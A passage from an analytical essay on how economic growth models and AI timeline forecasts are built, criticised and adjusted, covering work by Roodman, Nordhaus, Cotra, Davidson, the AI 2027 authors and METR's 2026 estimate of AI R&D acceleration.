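A smooth curve allows only one future, though, and history has had plagues and lucky inventions. Roodman hoped that including such randomness would make infinity possible but not inevitable. With Y for output, his equation is

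dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the accelerating growth from before, with B in place of k. The second lets output decay when δ is negative, as factories wear out and people forget skills. The last adds a random shock, dW, at every moment, and σ sets how large the shocks are. Someone might invent the wheel a thousand years early in one run of the model, while in another decay might outpace growth and the economy might never take off.

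The randomness in Roodman's equation did little to prevent infinity. He estimated B at 0.55, and the probability that a path starting in 2019 never reaches infinity was about 1 in 10^69. The median date was 2047, with a 95% confidence range of plus or minus 16 years that assumes the equation is right. The chance that the equation is wrong matters far more than the 1 in 10^69, as Ord and colleagues argued about reports of tiny risks.

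Roodman had wanted a softer answer, built a model partly to get it, and then reported that it hadn't worked. This is some reassurance that he didn't adjust the model until he liked the result. He also published how the date changes with the data:

| Data fitted | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE (preferred version) | 2047 |
| Same, with the oldest figures cut by up to 63% | 2050 |
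| Same, with the oldest figures raised up to 2.7 times | 2043 |
| Same as preferred, but stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 2041 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 2060 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

Large errors in the guesses about the Stone Age economy move the predicted date of infinity by only three or four years. Recent data matter much more. With data up to 2000, the preferred version of the model gives 2031. Adding just two observations, for 2010 and 2019, extends the data by nineteen years and moves the date sixteen years later, to 2047.

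A rough check against recent growth points to the same problem. Without the decay and the shocks, Roodman's equation gives a growth rate of 1/[B(T − t)]. In 2019, 28 years before the predicted infinity, that is about 6.5% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. The equation's growth rate is therefore already almost twice the actual one.

Roodman also ran a more demanding test of the fit. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700, simulated thousands of paths to 1820, and found that the actual figure for 1820 was higher than about 95% of them. When he repeated this for later dates, the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, and four figures since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly. He concludes that growth in the 19th century broke with the past, and that recent growth has been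 slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest. He doesn't know whether the slowdown is permanent or a pause of a century or so. The recent misses should count most for a forecast of 2047, and they all favour a later date.

### A version that collapses

Roodman illustrates why growth accelerates by imagining an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to four. With four times as much to invest, people raise each input from two units to six in the next generation. Tripling the inputs raises output ninefold, to 36.

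He then adds natural resources, which sunlight slowly replenishes and production uses up. In his simulation, the growing stock of resources makes the explosion happen about a thousand years earlier. But the explosion drains the resources, and output crashes to zero.

Roodman chose the numbers in this simulation to illustrate a possibility, so it is not evidence that a collapse is coming. He hopes it is unrealistic, since nobody in it changes course as the resources run out. However, it does prove that an economy can, in principle, have accelerating growth without ever reaching infinity, so the infinity in the simpler model is not a good enough reason to reject every model with accelerating growth.

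He considers other ways to remove the infinity. His equations assume that inventions spread instantly in infinitely small steps, but real inventions take time. Allowing for this would make output finite but could still leave it "stupendously big". Energy is a firmer limit, because the economy depends on a finite flow of energy from the sun and the Earth's interior.

Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable. Output could shoot up, plunge, or do some of each, and he thinks AI is the most likely cause of an upward explosion. This reading is easier to defend than the predicted date because it only requires that higher output leads to more of the things that produce output, strongly enough for growth to feed on itself. But if that feedback has weakened since the industrial revolution, the instability may have disappeared too, and a curve fitted to twelve thousand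 years of history could easily miss the change.

### Solow's steady growth

In the 1950s, the economists Robert Solow and Trevor Swan built a growth model that has no such explosion. It is mathematically close to Roodman's imaginary economy, except that labour and technology grow at fixed rates that don't depend on output. If technology improves by 1% a year however rich the economy becomes, investing more can't speed up that improvement, and growth settles to a constant rate. Solow had little patience with models that do explode, and joked that it is one thing to say a quantity will eventually pass any limit and quite another to say it will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

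Solow's fixed rate of technological progress is the clearest case of building the conclusion into the model, because steady growth almost never happens if all the inputs respond to output, as Roodman shows. There is evidence for Solow's assumption. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, through wars, depressions and several waves of new technology. But the fixed rate summarises that record without explaining it, so a forecaster who uses it for the rest of this century is assuming that whatever kept growth steady will continue to do so.

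Roodman makes every input respond to output because he finds that more realistic in the long run, which makes explosions the normal result in his model. His assumption is more plausible than Solow's over the past twelve thousand years, but less so over the past two hundred. Solow later wrote that the steady state was a reasonable place for growth theory to start but might be "a dangerous place for it to end".

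### The children who weren't born

One promising explanation for why growth stopped accelerating is the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as societies get richer. For most of history, more food meant more people, more people had more ideas, and some of those ideas produced more food. Once richer parents stopped having more children, extra output no longer produced extra people.

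Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this to explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the past 150 years. He asks whether explosive growth, which he defines as world output growing by more than 30% a year, could happen by 2100. Davidson notes that the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year, it would double every two or three years.

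In this account, advanced AI matters because it could repair the broken link. A company can't turn its profits into more people, but it could turn them into more computers running AI workers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which builds on Davidson's report, describes this as rekindling the increasing returns that once made growth accelerate. (Increasing returns means that doubling every input more than doubles output.)

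This response relies more on evidence than Solow's does, since the fall in births is well documented and happened at roughly the right time. It also means that infinity in 2047 is no longer the default forecast, and that explosive growth depends on whether AI can replace most human work. We can't use Roodman's curve to predict when that will happen, because the curve, fitted to data going back to 10,000 BCE, describes how fast growth accelerated while rising output led to larger populations.

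Roodman's illustrative model includes a version of the shift to smaller families but still explodes, partly because parents in it invest more in each child's education. Whether smaller families are enough to stop an explosion depends on how large these effects are, and he picked the numbers for illustration, so the question remains open.

A related objection is that ideas are getting harder to find. Suppose a 1% improvement in technology changes the amount of new technology that each dollar of research produces by φ%. A negative φ means that research gets harder. Roodman's illustrative economy still tends to explode unless φ is below −9, and he estimates φ at about −3 from American data for 1930 to 2015. So harder research alone doesn't remove the explosion, at least while population and everything else still respond to output. The argument about children is the stronger objection because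 it directly contradicts that condition.

### Nordhaus looks for signs of an approach

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus asks what economists would observe if computing were about to make growth accelerate sharply, then looks for those signs in US data.

He starts from the fact that the cost of computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2012, while the whole economy grew far more slowly. Consumers still need physical goods such as food, and production still needs workers, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on how easily computing can substitute for these other things. If it substitutes easily, firms and consumers shift towards the part of the economy that improves fastest, and growth speeds up. Otherwise, the slow-improving parts take up a growing share of total spending and hold growth back.

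An elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between computing and labour means that when computing gets 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 1.25% more computing per unit of labour. Because use rises by more than the price falls, computing's share of total income grows. In one of Nordhaus's simulations with this elasticity, the number of workers is constant and technology makes capital 10% more productive each year. Economic growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays the same.

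If the model is right, productivity growth should rise as the acceleration approaches, but it was slowing, according to a forum summary called *Are we approaching the singularity?* The share of income that goes to owners of capital should also climb towards 100%. Nordhaus ran six tests of this kind, and *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, reports that the best estimates for four of them had the wrong sign. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which the forum summary interprets as not before 2100.

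Of all these responses, Nordhaus's depends least on what he wanted to find, because the data could have contradicted him. He says his paper is neither for nor against the singularity, and he hoped economists would keep repeating the tests to track whether it was approaching. The tests' main weakness is that they can only detect a gradual acceleration. If AI suddenly became able to do many jobs it couldn't do before, elasticities estimated from earlier decades would give little warning. We also can't infer from the 2015 results how today's AI would score. The evidence that the singularity was not near in 2015 is much stronger than the evidence that it won't happen before 2100.

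Nordhaus also describes an earlier case in which the conclusion depended on an easily overlooked assumption. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, yet he expected no great acceleration in productivity. Nordhaus thinks that computers this capable would probably cause such an acceleration. Simon's analysis assumed that capital's share of income would stay nearly constant, but that share is likely to be one of the first things to change in an economy where machines can replace everyone.

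### GATE and the ideal investor

Modellers who expect AI to automate work can include limits on growth from the start. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation that links three models. In the first, spending on chips and research produces computing power; in the second, computing power lets AI automate more tasks; and in the third, automation raises economic output, part of which pays for more AI. This loop could produce explosive growth, but the simulation includes several constraints. Building factories and data centres quickly costs extra, hardware efficiency has a ceiling, and energy and waste heat limit computation. Users can also add a resource whose supply is fixed, such as land.

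These brakes have better support than Solow's fixed rate because each represents something an engineer or economist could measure. Their sizes are much less certain, and users can change many of them. The model also leaves out things that could raise or lower growth, such as technological progress outside AI and new kinds of work that appear as AI automates the old ones.

*GATE*'s investment figures need particular care because an imaginary "benevolent social planner" chooses how much to invest in AI, aiming to maximise the value of everyone's consumption over time. In the basic version, this planner also knows the future perfectly. Most economic forecasts instead base investment on what companies and households are likely to do. The investment level in *GATE* is optimal only in the sense that an ideal investor would choose it if the rest of the model were true, and real investors may behave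 very differently.

The modellers say they used a planner to avoid arbitrary choices about how AI markets work. They also provide two optional adjustments. One makes the planner uncertain about how much computing power automation will take, which they expect to lower investment. The other makes the planner ignore some of the benefits that AI research brings to everyone else, as a private company would, which also lowers investment. The user sets the size of this second effect.

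Both adjustments are sensible and describe real features of investment, but they make it harder to learn from a mismatch. Suppose the recommended spending on AI in the basic version is far higher than what companies actually spend. Investors may be unsure about AI, or unable to capture all of its benefits. The model may also overestimate what AI will earn, in which case its growth forecast is too high as well. A user who turns up the two adjustments until investment looks realistic has assumed that the model doesn't overestimate those earnings. Evidence about how uncertain investors are, or how much of the value of AI research goes to other companies, would help to justify the settings. Without such evidence, a realistic investment figure gives no extra reason to believe the growth forecast.

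## How do builders of AI timeline models turn outputs they doubt into forecasts?

Growth models predict economic output, while timeline models predict when AI will reach a stated ability, such as doing all of a company's coding. The predicted dates usually break no physical limit, so a modeller who doubts one can't dismiss it as impossible. She has to find an input to correct, a part of the model's structure to change, or a reason to adjust the date by hand. The builders of the best-known timeline models have publicly made all three kinds of change since 2020.

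### Using the brain as a yardstick

In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated when a developer could afford enough computation to train a transformative AI system. The calculation has two parts, as Epoch AI explains in a guide to the report.

The first half estimates how much computation training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into making one. The answer depends on what counts as making it, and she used six comparisons, or anchors, with a weight on each:

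| Anchor | What it compares AI training to | Typical number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized AI that gets feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A brain-sized AI with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | A brain-sized AI that gets feedback within days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
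| Long-horizon network | A brain-sized AI that gets feedback after weeks to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition. Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were far too low.

Ajeya Cotra adjusted the lifetime anchor in her model because she didn't believe its initial result. The raw arithmetic gave 10^27 operations, which implied a substantial chance that systems no bigger than AlphaStar, an AI that played the video game StarCraft II, would be transformative, and they weren't. She also noted that human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. So she raised the figure tenfold and gave the anchor little weight.

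The second half estimates when a developer could pay for this much computation. Cotra assumed that the computation needed would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the richest country's GDP. Multiplying these trends gives the growth of effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it.

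A simplified calculation shows how the model produces a date. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. The medium-horizon anchor requires 300 billion times as many. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold every year, it will reach that level in about 21 years, in 2041. Cotra assumed slower growth after 2025, so her dates were later. Her full model gave about an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

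Cotra chose 2050 as her median estimate because a round number wouldn't suggest too much precision. She also thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, since it ignored bottlenecks such as regulation, and too low for late ones, since researchers would have time to find other routes to advanced AI.

### Davidson adds a feedback loop

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson kept Cotra's estimates of the computation required but let AI speed up its own development. As AI automates more tasks in his model, software research, chip research and the whole economy grow faster, and a richer economy pays for larger training runs. He also allowed a higher maximum spend. His median date for AI that could do practically all mental work was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for Cotra's model.

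Davidson mainly wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of mental work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of it. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times more effective compute. A rough calculation that assumed no help from AI gave eight years. Modeling human research and investment more carefully raised that to twelve, and adding AI's help cut it to five. When he drew the inputs at random, the median was three.

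Davidson then adjusted the results using his own judgment. The model left out sudden leaps in ability, which would shorten the transition, and delays in training and using new systems, which would lengthen it. So he kept the median at about three years and widened the range. The model gave an 80% chance of a transition lasting between 0.8 and 12.5 years, and Davidson's own range was 0.3 to 20 years. This is a sensible way to handle omissions that push in opposite directions, although the model provides no basis for deciding how much wider the range should be.

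### A mistake in the least-studied input

By 2026, Cotra's date looked much too late to most forecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander traces the problem using a report card by John Crox, which compared the assumptions with later data. Cotra and Davidson had predicted spending and chip prices quite well, but they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. According to Alexander, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

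In the simplified calculation, this change alone cuts the time from 21 years to 11 and moves the date from 2041 to 2031. Davidson's model gave 2030 when Crox put in the newer figures.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, whereas a transformative system might need advances on several problems at once. This adjustment, though plausible, moved her estimate further from the truth. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already found the big improvements. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this component than on any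 of the model's other three main components.

Her smaller errors also made the date too late, so the errors didn't cancel out. The model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median that forecasters held by 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research had criticised it for treating important growth rates as single numbers. Drawing the rate of algorithmic progress from a wide range would have produced more simulation runs with early dates, and might have helped her see which input most needed work.

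Alexander concludes that one bad estimate can ruin an otherwise good model. When Cotra revised her own forecast in 2022, her median moved to 2040. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that she listed about five changes, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. Different changes to a model with this many inputs can produce an earlier date, so getting 2030 from one correction doesn't prove that the rest of the model is right. The 2030 figure was also still a forecast when Alexander wrote, and he compared it with other people's forecasts.

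### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates coding in March 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. They published it with a timelines model that forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

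By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate from tests of AI itself, so they had less need for comparisons with brains. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had been measuring their time horizons. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds on 80% of the test tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In the simpler of its two methods, Lifland's group started from a time horizon of 15 minutes, assumed it was doubling every four and a half months, and calculated when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, while his co-forecaster thought six weeks would be enough.

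They gave about 45% weight to a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Adding up all the doublings, however many there are, gives a finite total:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

This is another finite-time blow-up, like Roodman's. A computational physicist who writes as titotal made it the main target of *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. titotal pointed out that the date of the blow-up depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%, not on the starting time horizon. When a Reddit user had started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026.

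The time horizon required for a superhuman coder also hardly affects the forecast. At 2,000 working hours a year, a six-week time horizon is about ten doublings from 15 minutes, and a ten-year one is about sixteen. If every doubling took four and a half months, the two thresholds would be about 28 months apart, but on the superexponential curve the gap is only eight months. A forecaster who trusts this curve can therefore be confident about when a superhuman coder will arrive while being very unsure what it requires.

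The original model set the percentage at exactly 10% in every rollout, but its value matters a lot. Infinity would come after 45 months at 10%, 56 months at 8%, and 30 months at 15%.

### The reply

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that how easily a time horizon doubles should depend on how capable the AI is. If today's AI had a time horizon of nanoseconds, its doublings should also be much slower, and the whole curve should shift to a later date. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but it isn't evidence for the 10%.

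Lifland later tried to check that number against his blind judgements of how hard various jumps in time horizon would be. His judgements about hours and weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, while those about weeks and years implied 30% less. No single percentage fitted both, but he couldn't find a better curve that was equally simple, so he kept the same type of curve with a median of 8%.

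The authors also defend the idea of an infinite time horizon. It means only that an AI succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of any length, measured by how long they would take a person. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length might meet that standard, so an infinite time horizon is more plausible than infinite economic output. If such an AI needs only a finite amount of effective compute, the curve must reach infinity at a finite point. titotal finds infinite time horizons unreasonable and notes that the original write-up didn't fully endorse this argument. The authors now think they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance.

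On this definition, the authors have a good case that the curve will eventually bend upwards, but a weaker case for when it will. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial at time horizons of weeks to months, and in early 2025 the measured horizons were well short of that.

titotal's other main objection was that the model fitted the past badly. Run backwards, it implied that AI research in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, while one of its own forecasters thought AI tools had sped research up by 3% to 30%. The authors traced this to a bug. The code had to fill in how much AI would speed up research between the present, when they put it at 1.1 times, and the arrival of a superhuman coder, when Lifland put it at 8.5 times. Halfway along, the code gave 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the extra speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives 1.87 at the halfway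 point. Fixing this moved the median nine months later.

The repaired superexponential curve also matched past time horizons much better. The authors admit that this was partly luck, because they hadn't tested the fit before publishing, and that a test would have exposed the bug. Even a good fit is weak evidence for a forecast. titotal drew six curves that could each be defended as fitting the eleven available measurements, and their predictions for the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. The authors said they liked and agreed with this part of the critique.

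The more complicated method, which the group preferred, began by forecasting when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, which put this between early 2026 and early 2027 with 80% confidence. The simulation instead used ranges that each forecaster entered by hand, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. His wider range was probably more sensible, since early data make it very hard to tell where such a curve will level off. But a reader looking at the graph could easily have thought that the scores determined the date. The group says it had explained its adjustments, but it agrees that it hadn't made them clear enough and revised the text.

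The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing everything the two found, plus a few smaller problems, moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. So titotal was right that the model deserved much less trust than its graphs suggested, though 2027 remained a serious possibility, as the group held, at least if one accepts the rest of its assumptions.

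titotal and the authors still disagree about how complex the model should be. titotal thinks that extra parts make a model worse when data are scarce, because they give the modeller more ways to build in the answer she wants. The authors say that they would have to adjust by intuition for anything important they left out, and that putting a number on it is more transparent. Either way, the forecast depends on judgement. A critic can find an explicit number more easily, as titotal did, but only by reading the code.

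### Three to five years later, then back again

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) puts the date for a superhuman coder three to five years later than the group's old model did, depending on which version of the old model is compared. In the forecasters' rough breakdown of the five-year difference, expecting less help from AI before it fully automates coding added two years. They expected less partly because of the bug and partly because the old model had ignored how research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. New estimates of the inputs, mostly for the time-horizon trend, added another year. Slower growth in computing power and staff added a year, and so did recognising that researchers need computing power for experiments.

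Most of this came from rethinking the model. Slower-than-expected growth in 80% time horizons accounted for only about 0.6 years.

The new model's main coding milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that a company would rather keep than its human engineers. The earlier milestone, the superhuman coder, had to match a company with 30 times as many engineers, each as good as its best one and working 30 times faster. AC is a lower bar because a company that would choose the AI might still find some of its engineers useful.

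These are the medians the two main forecasters published after making their own adjustments. The first row is for a superhuman coder and the rest are for AC.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | First models, with later dates to allow for what they left out |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | New model with less early help from AI |
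| First quarter of 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons and better coding agents |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods using uplift and revenue |

The next change came mostly from new evidence. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that coding agents had improved faster than the forecasters expected. METR had updated its measurements, and new systems had stayed on the faster trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

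Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought AC would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The cut could be a good correction, because if an AI is more useful than its time horizon suggests, that is a reason to think AC needs a shorter time horizon. But METR can't measure how impressive a system feels, so this part of the revision is much harder to check than the new doubling time.

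By August, both forecasters were close to where they had started sixteen months earlier. Their first guesses may have been good, or their models may have moved back towards what they already believed. The August forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible. The forecasters hadn't consistently made this assumption before, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

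### Replacing the time horizon

To predict AC from time horizons, a forecaster has to guess both how strongly the curve bends and how long a time horizon AC requires. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa points out that changing only the input for the bend could move the forecast for AC from 2028 to 2049. He built a model that leaves out time horizons and has 8 inputs instead of 33.

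Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, kept theirs but added two alternatives. The one they like best uses uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. In the simplest version, Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months, and the uplift needed for AC at 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

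log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Starting in August 2026, the formula gives May 2028. This calculation is much easier to argue with than a simulation with 33 inputs. The most uncertain number is current uplift. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4. With an uplift of 1.2 the formula gives May 2029, and with 4 it gives September 2027.

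The other alternative uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters extrapolate this trend and guess how much such a company would be earning when it reaches AC. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

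### Moving the date by hand

These forecasters all use their own judgment as well as the model's output. In April 2025, Lifland's two methods gave medians of August 2027 and December 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, but he published 2030, mainly because things missing from the models seemed more likely to delay it than to hasten it. In the December post he wrote that he was glad he had made this adjustment and that 2030 now looked more accurate. Correcting the errors that critics found moved the simpler method's median to late 2029, which supports him. But he was comparing 2030 with the output of a better model, since nobody could yet check the date itself.

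Lifland made the same kind of adjustment to the new model, but a smaller one relative to his uncertainty, because he and his colleagues had tested it more thoroughly. To account for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data, he moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. For the period after AC, he adjusted toward faster progress, raising the chance of superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model left out some kinds of automation. Cotra's experience is a warning about such adjustments, since she also had sensible reasons for expecting slower progress. Lifland's adjustments are easier to assess because he gives the number before and after each one.

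In December, Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides. In August, he moved the median one month earlier and became slightly more confident.

Brendan Halstead, who joined the August update, thought his model's output was too confident. He cut its 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. He listed reasons for both earlier and later dates, including the possibility that the AI's reliability and honesty will improve more slowly than its technical skill. The robot analyst's discounting formula would give about the same results if Halstead put 80% weight on the model and otherwise expected a 20% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. Those figures seem reasonable for someone who thinks his model might be wrong, though he didn't present his adjustment this way.

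For the time after AC, he adjusted the model's results with explicit rules. In a quarter of the rollouts, he required at least six months between AC and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, to allow for delays the model might have missed. He also capped many of the longest waits, because the model ignored faster chip production. A critic can rerun the forecast with different numbers in these rules, which isn't possible with an adjustment made by eye.

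The published ranges differ more than the medians. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of AC by April 2030. Halstead gave the same chance by January 2050, and Lifland by October 2070. All three used the same basic model, so these gaps come from their inputs and adjustments.

### Do three agreeing methods count as three?

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date for AC. He says he guessed the inputs without calculating the results in his head, and he takes the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

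Agreement is strong evidence when methods make unrelated mistakes. Suppose each method is typically wrong by two years, in the sense that its error has a standard deviation of two years. The average of three has an error of

2 × √((1 + 2ρ) / 3) years

where ρ is the correlation between the methods' errors. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the average is typically wrong by about 1.2 years. If ρ is 0.7, it is wrong by about 1.8, so the second and third methods have added very little.

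Close agreement between methods can be a sign that their errors are related. Three methods with unrelated two-year errors would give dates within six months of one another less than 2% of the time. When methods do agree that closely, either each is far more accurate than its builder thought, or they have errors in common.

Kokotajlo's three methods could easily share mistakes because they use the same model, with the same assumptions about chips, staff and how much AI speeds up research. They differ only in how they estimate the effective compute that AC requires. If the model's growth rate for computing power is too high, all three dates will be too early. Kokotajlo also chose the threshold for each method, and someone who already expects AC around 2028 may find a one-year time horizon, a 20-fold uplift and a matching level of revenue equally natural. The subconscious bias that he and his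 colleagues admit is possible could therefore affect all three dates in the same way.

The methods rely partly on different evidence. If Anthropic's employees exaggerate how much AI helps them, that distorts the uplift estimate but not the company's sales. The new methods also make the forecast depend less on how sharply the time-horizon curve bends. That dependence had been the forecast's worst weakness, so Kokotajlo is justified in being somewhat more confident.

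Comparing forecasters suggests that agreement among one person's methods shouldn't add much confidence. Changing the method barely moved Kokotajlo's date, but Lifland had the same three methods available and his final median was more than two years later, partly because of his adjustments by hand. Kwa's model is a somewhat more independent check, although he borrowed much of its structure from the AI Futures Model and took some of its inputs from other timeline models. Its median for automating 99% of AI research and development is 2032. That later date doesn't contradict Kokotajlo's, because the milestone is more demanding than AC and Kwa deliberately chose cautious assumptions. A better test would be for three people to set the inputs for one method each, without seeing one another's numbers, before comparing the dates.

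## What should happen when a measurement falls outside the range a model expected?

Less than three months after the AI Futures Project published its August 2026 forecasts, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. That measurement was very unlikely under the project's model. Forecasters had to decide whether the measurement was wrong, the model's inputs were off, or the model was missing something, and they reached quite different conclusions.

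### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews with employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its AI for free.

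For the main number, METR compared how fast scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement was "around twice", and it said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

The 1.9 depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's older scores may be too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would be a reason to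 prefer Anthropic's own scores. The index consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may have sped up less.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that Anthropic hadn't simply started scaling up its training runs faster. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) gives one reason to trust METR's judgement, which is that its team hadn't expected much acceleration and so wasn't just confirming what it already believed.

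A pseudonymous forum user, dprkay (2026), reinterpreted the published chart in *dprkay's Shortform* as a one-off jump when Anthropic built its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. This fits the points quite well, but implies less progress for 2027 than a steady 1.9 times would, since nobody can count on another jump. dprkay also lists hiring as a possible cause, because two of the eleven researchers METR quotes named it as one of the biggest factors, and thinks the whole pattern might be noise. Even so, dprkay's best guess is that the pace is now about double the old rate, up from around 1.5 times for much of 2026.

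### Why twice as fast was such a surprise

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had to turn METR's estimate into something their model predicts, which is how much AI itself speeds up progress. They settled on 1.7 times. A rough version of the calculation takes 80% of the extra pace:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

In August, even the group's most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The group had also judged at the time that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the speed of the *AI 2027* scenario. A speed-up of 1.7 times would put the world five months ahead of the scenario.

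But the same calculation gives a much less surprising answer with the other numbers METR published. If the true pace is 1.4 times the old one, AI's contribution is about 1.3, and if it is 1.3 times, the contribution is about 1.24. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had already expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. So the model may have failed badly or hardly at all, depending on which pace in METR's range is correct.

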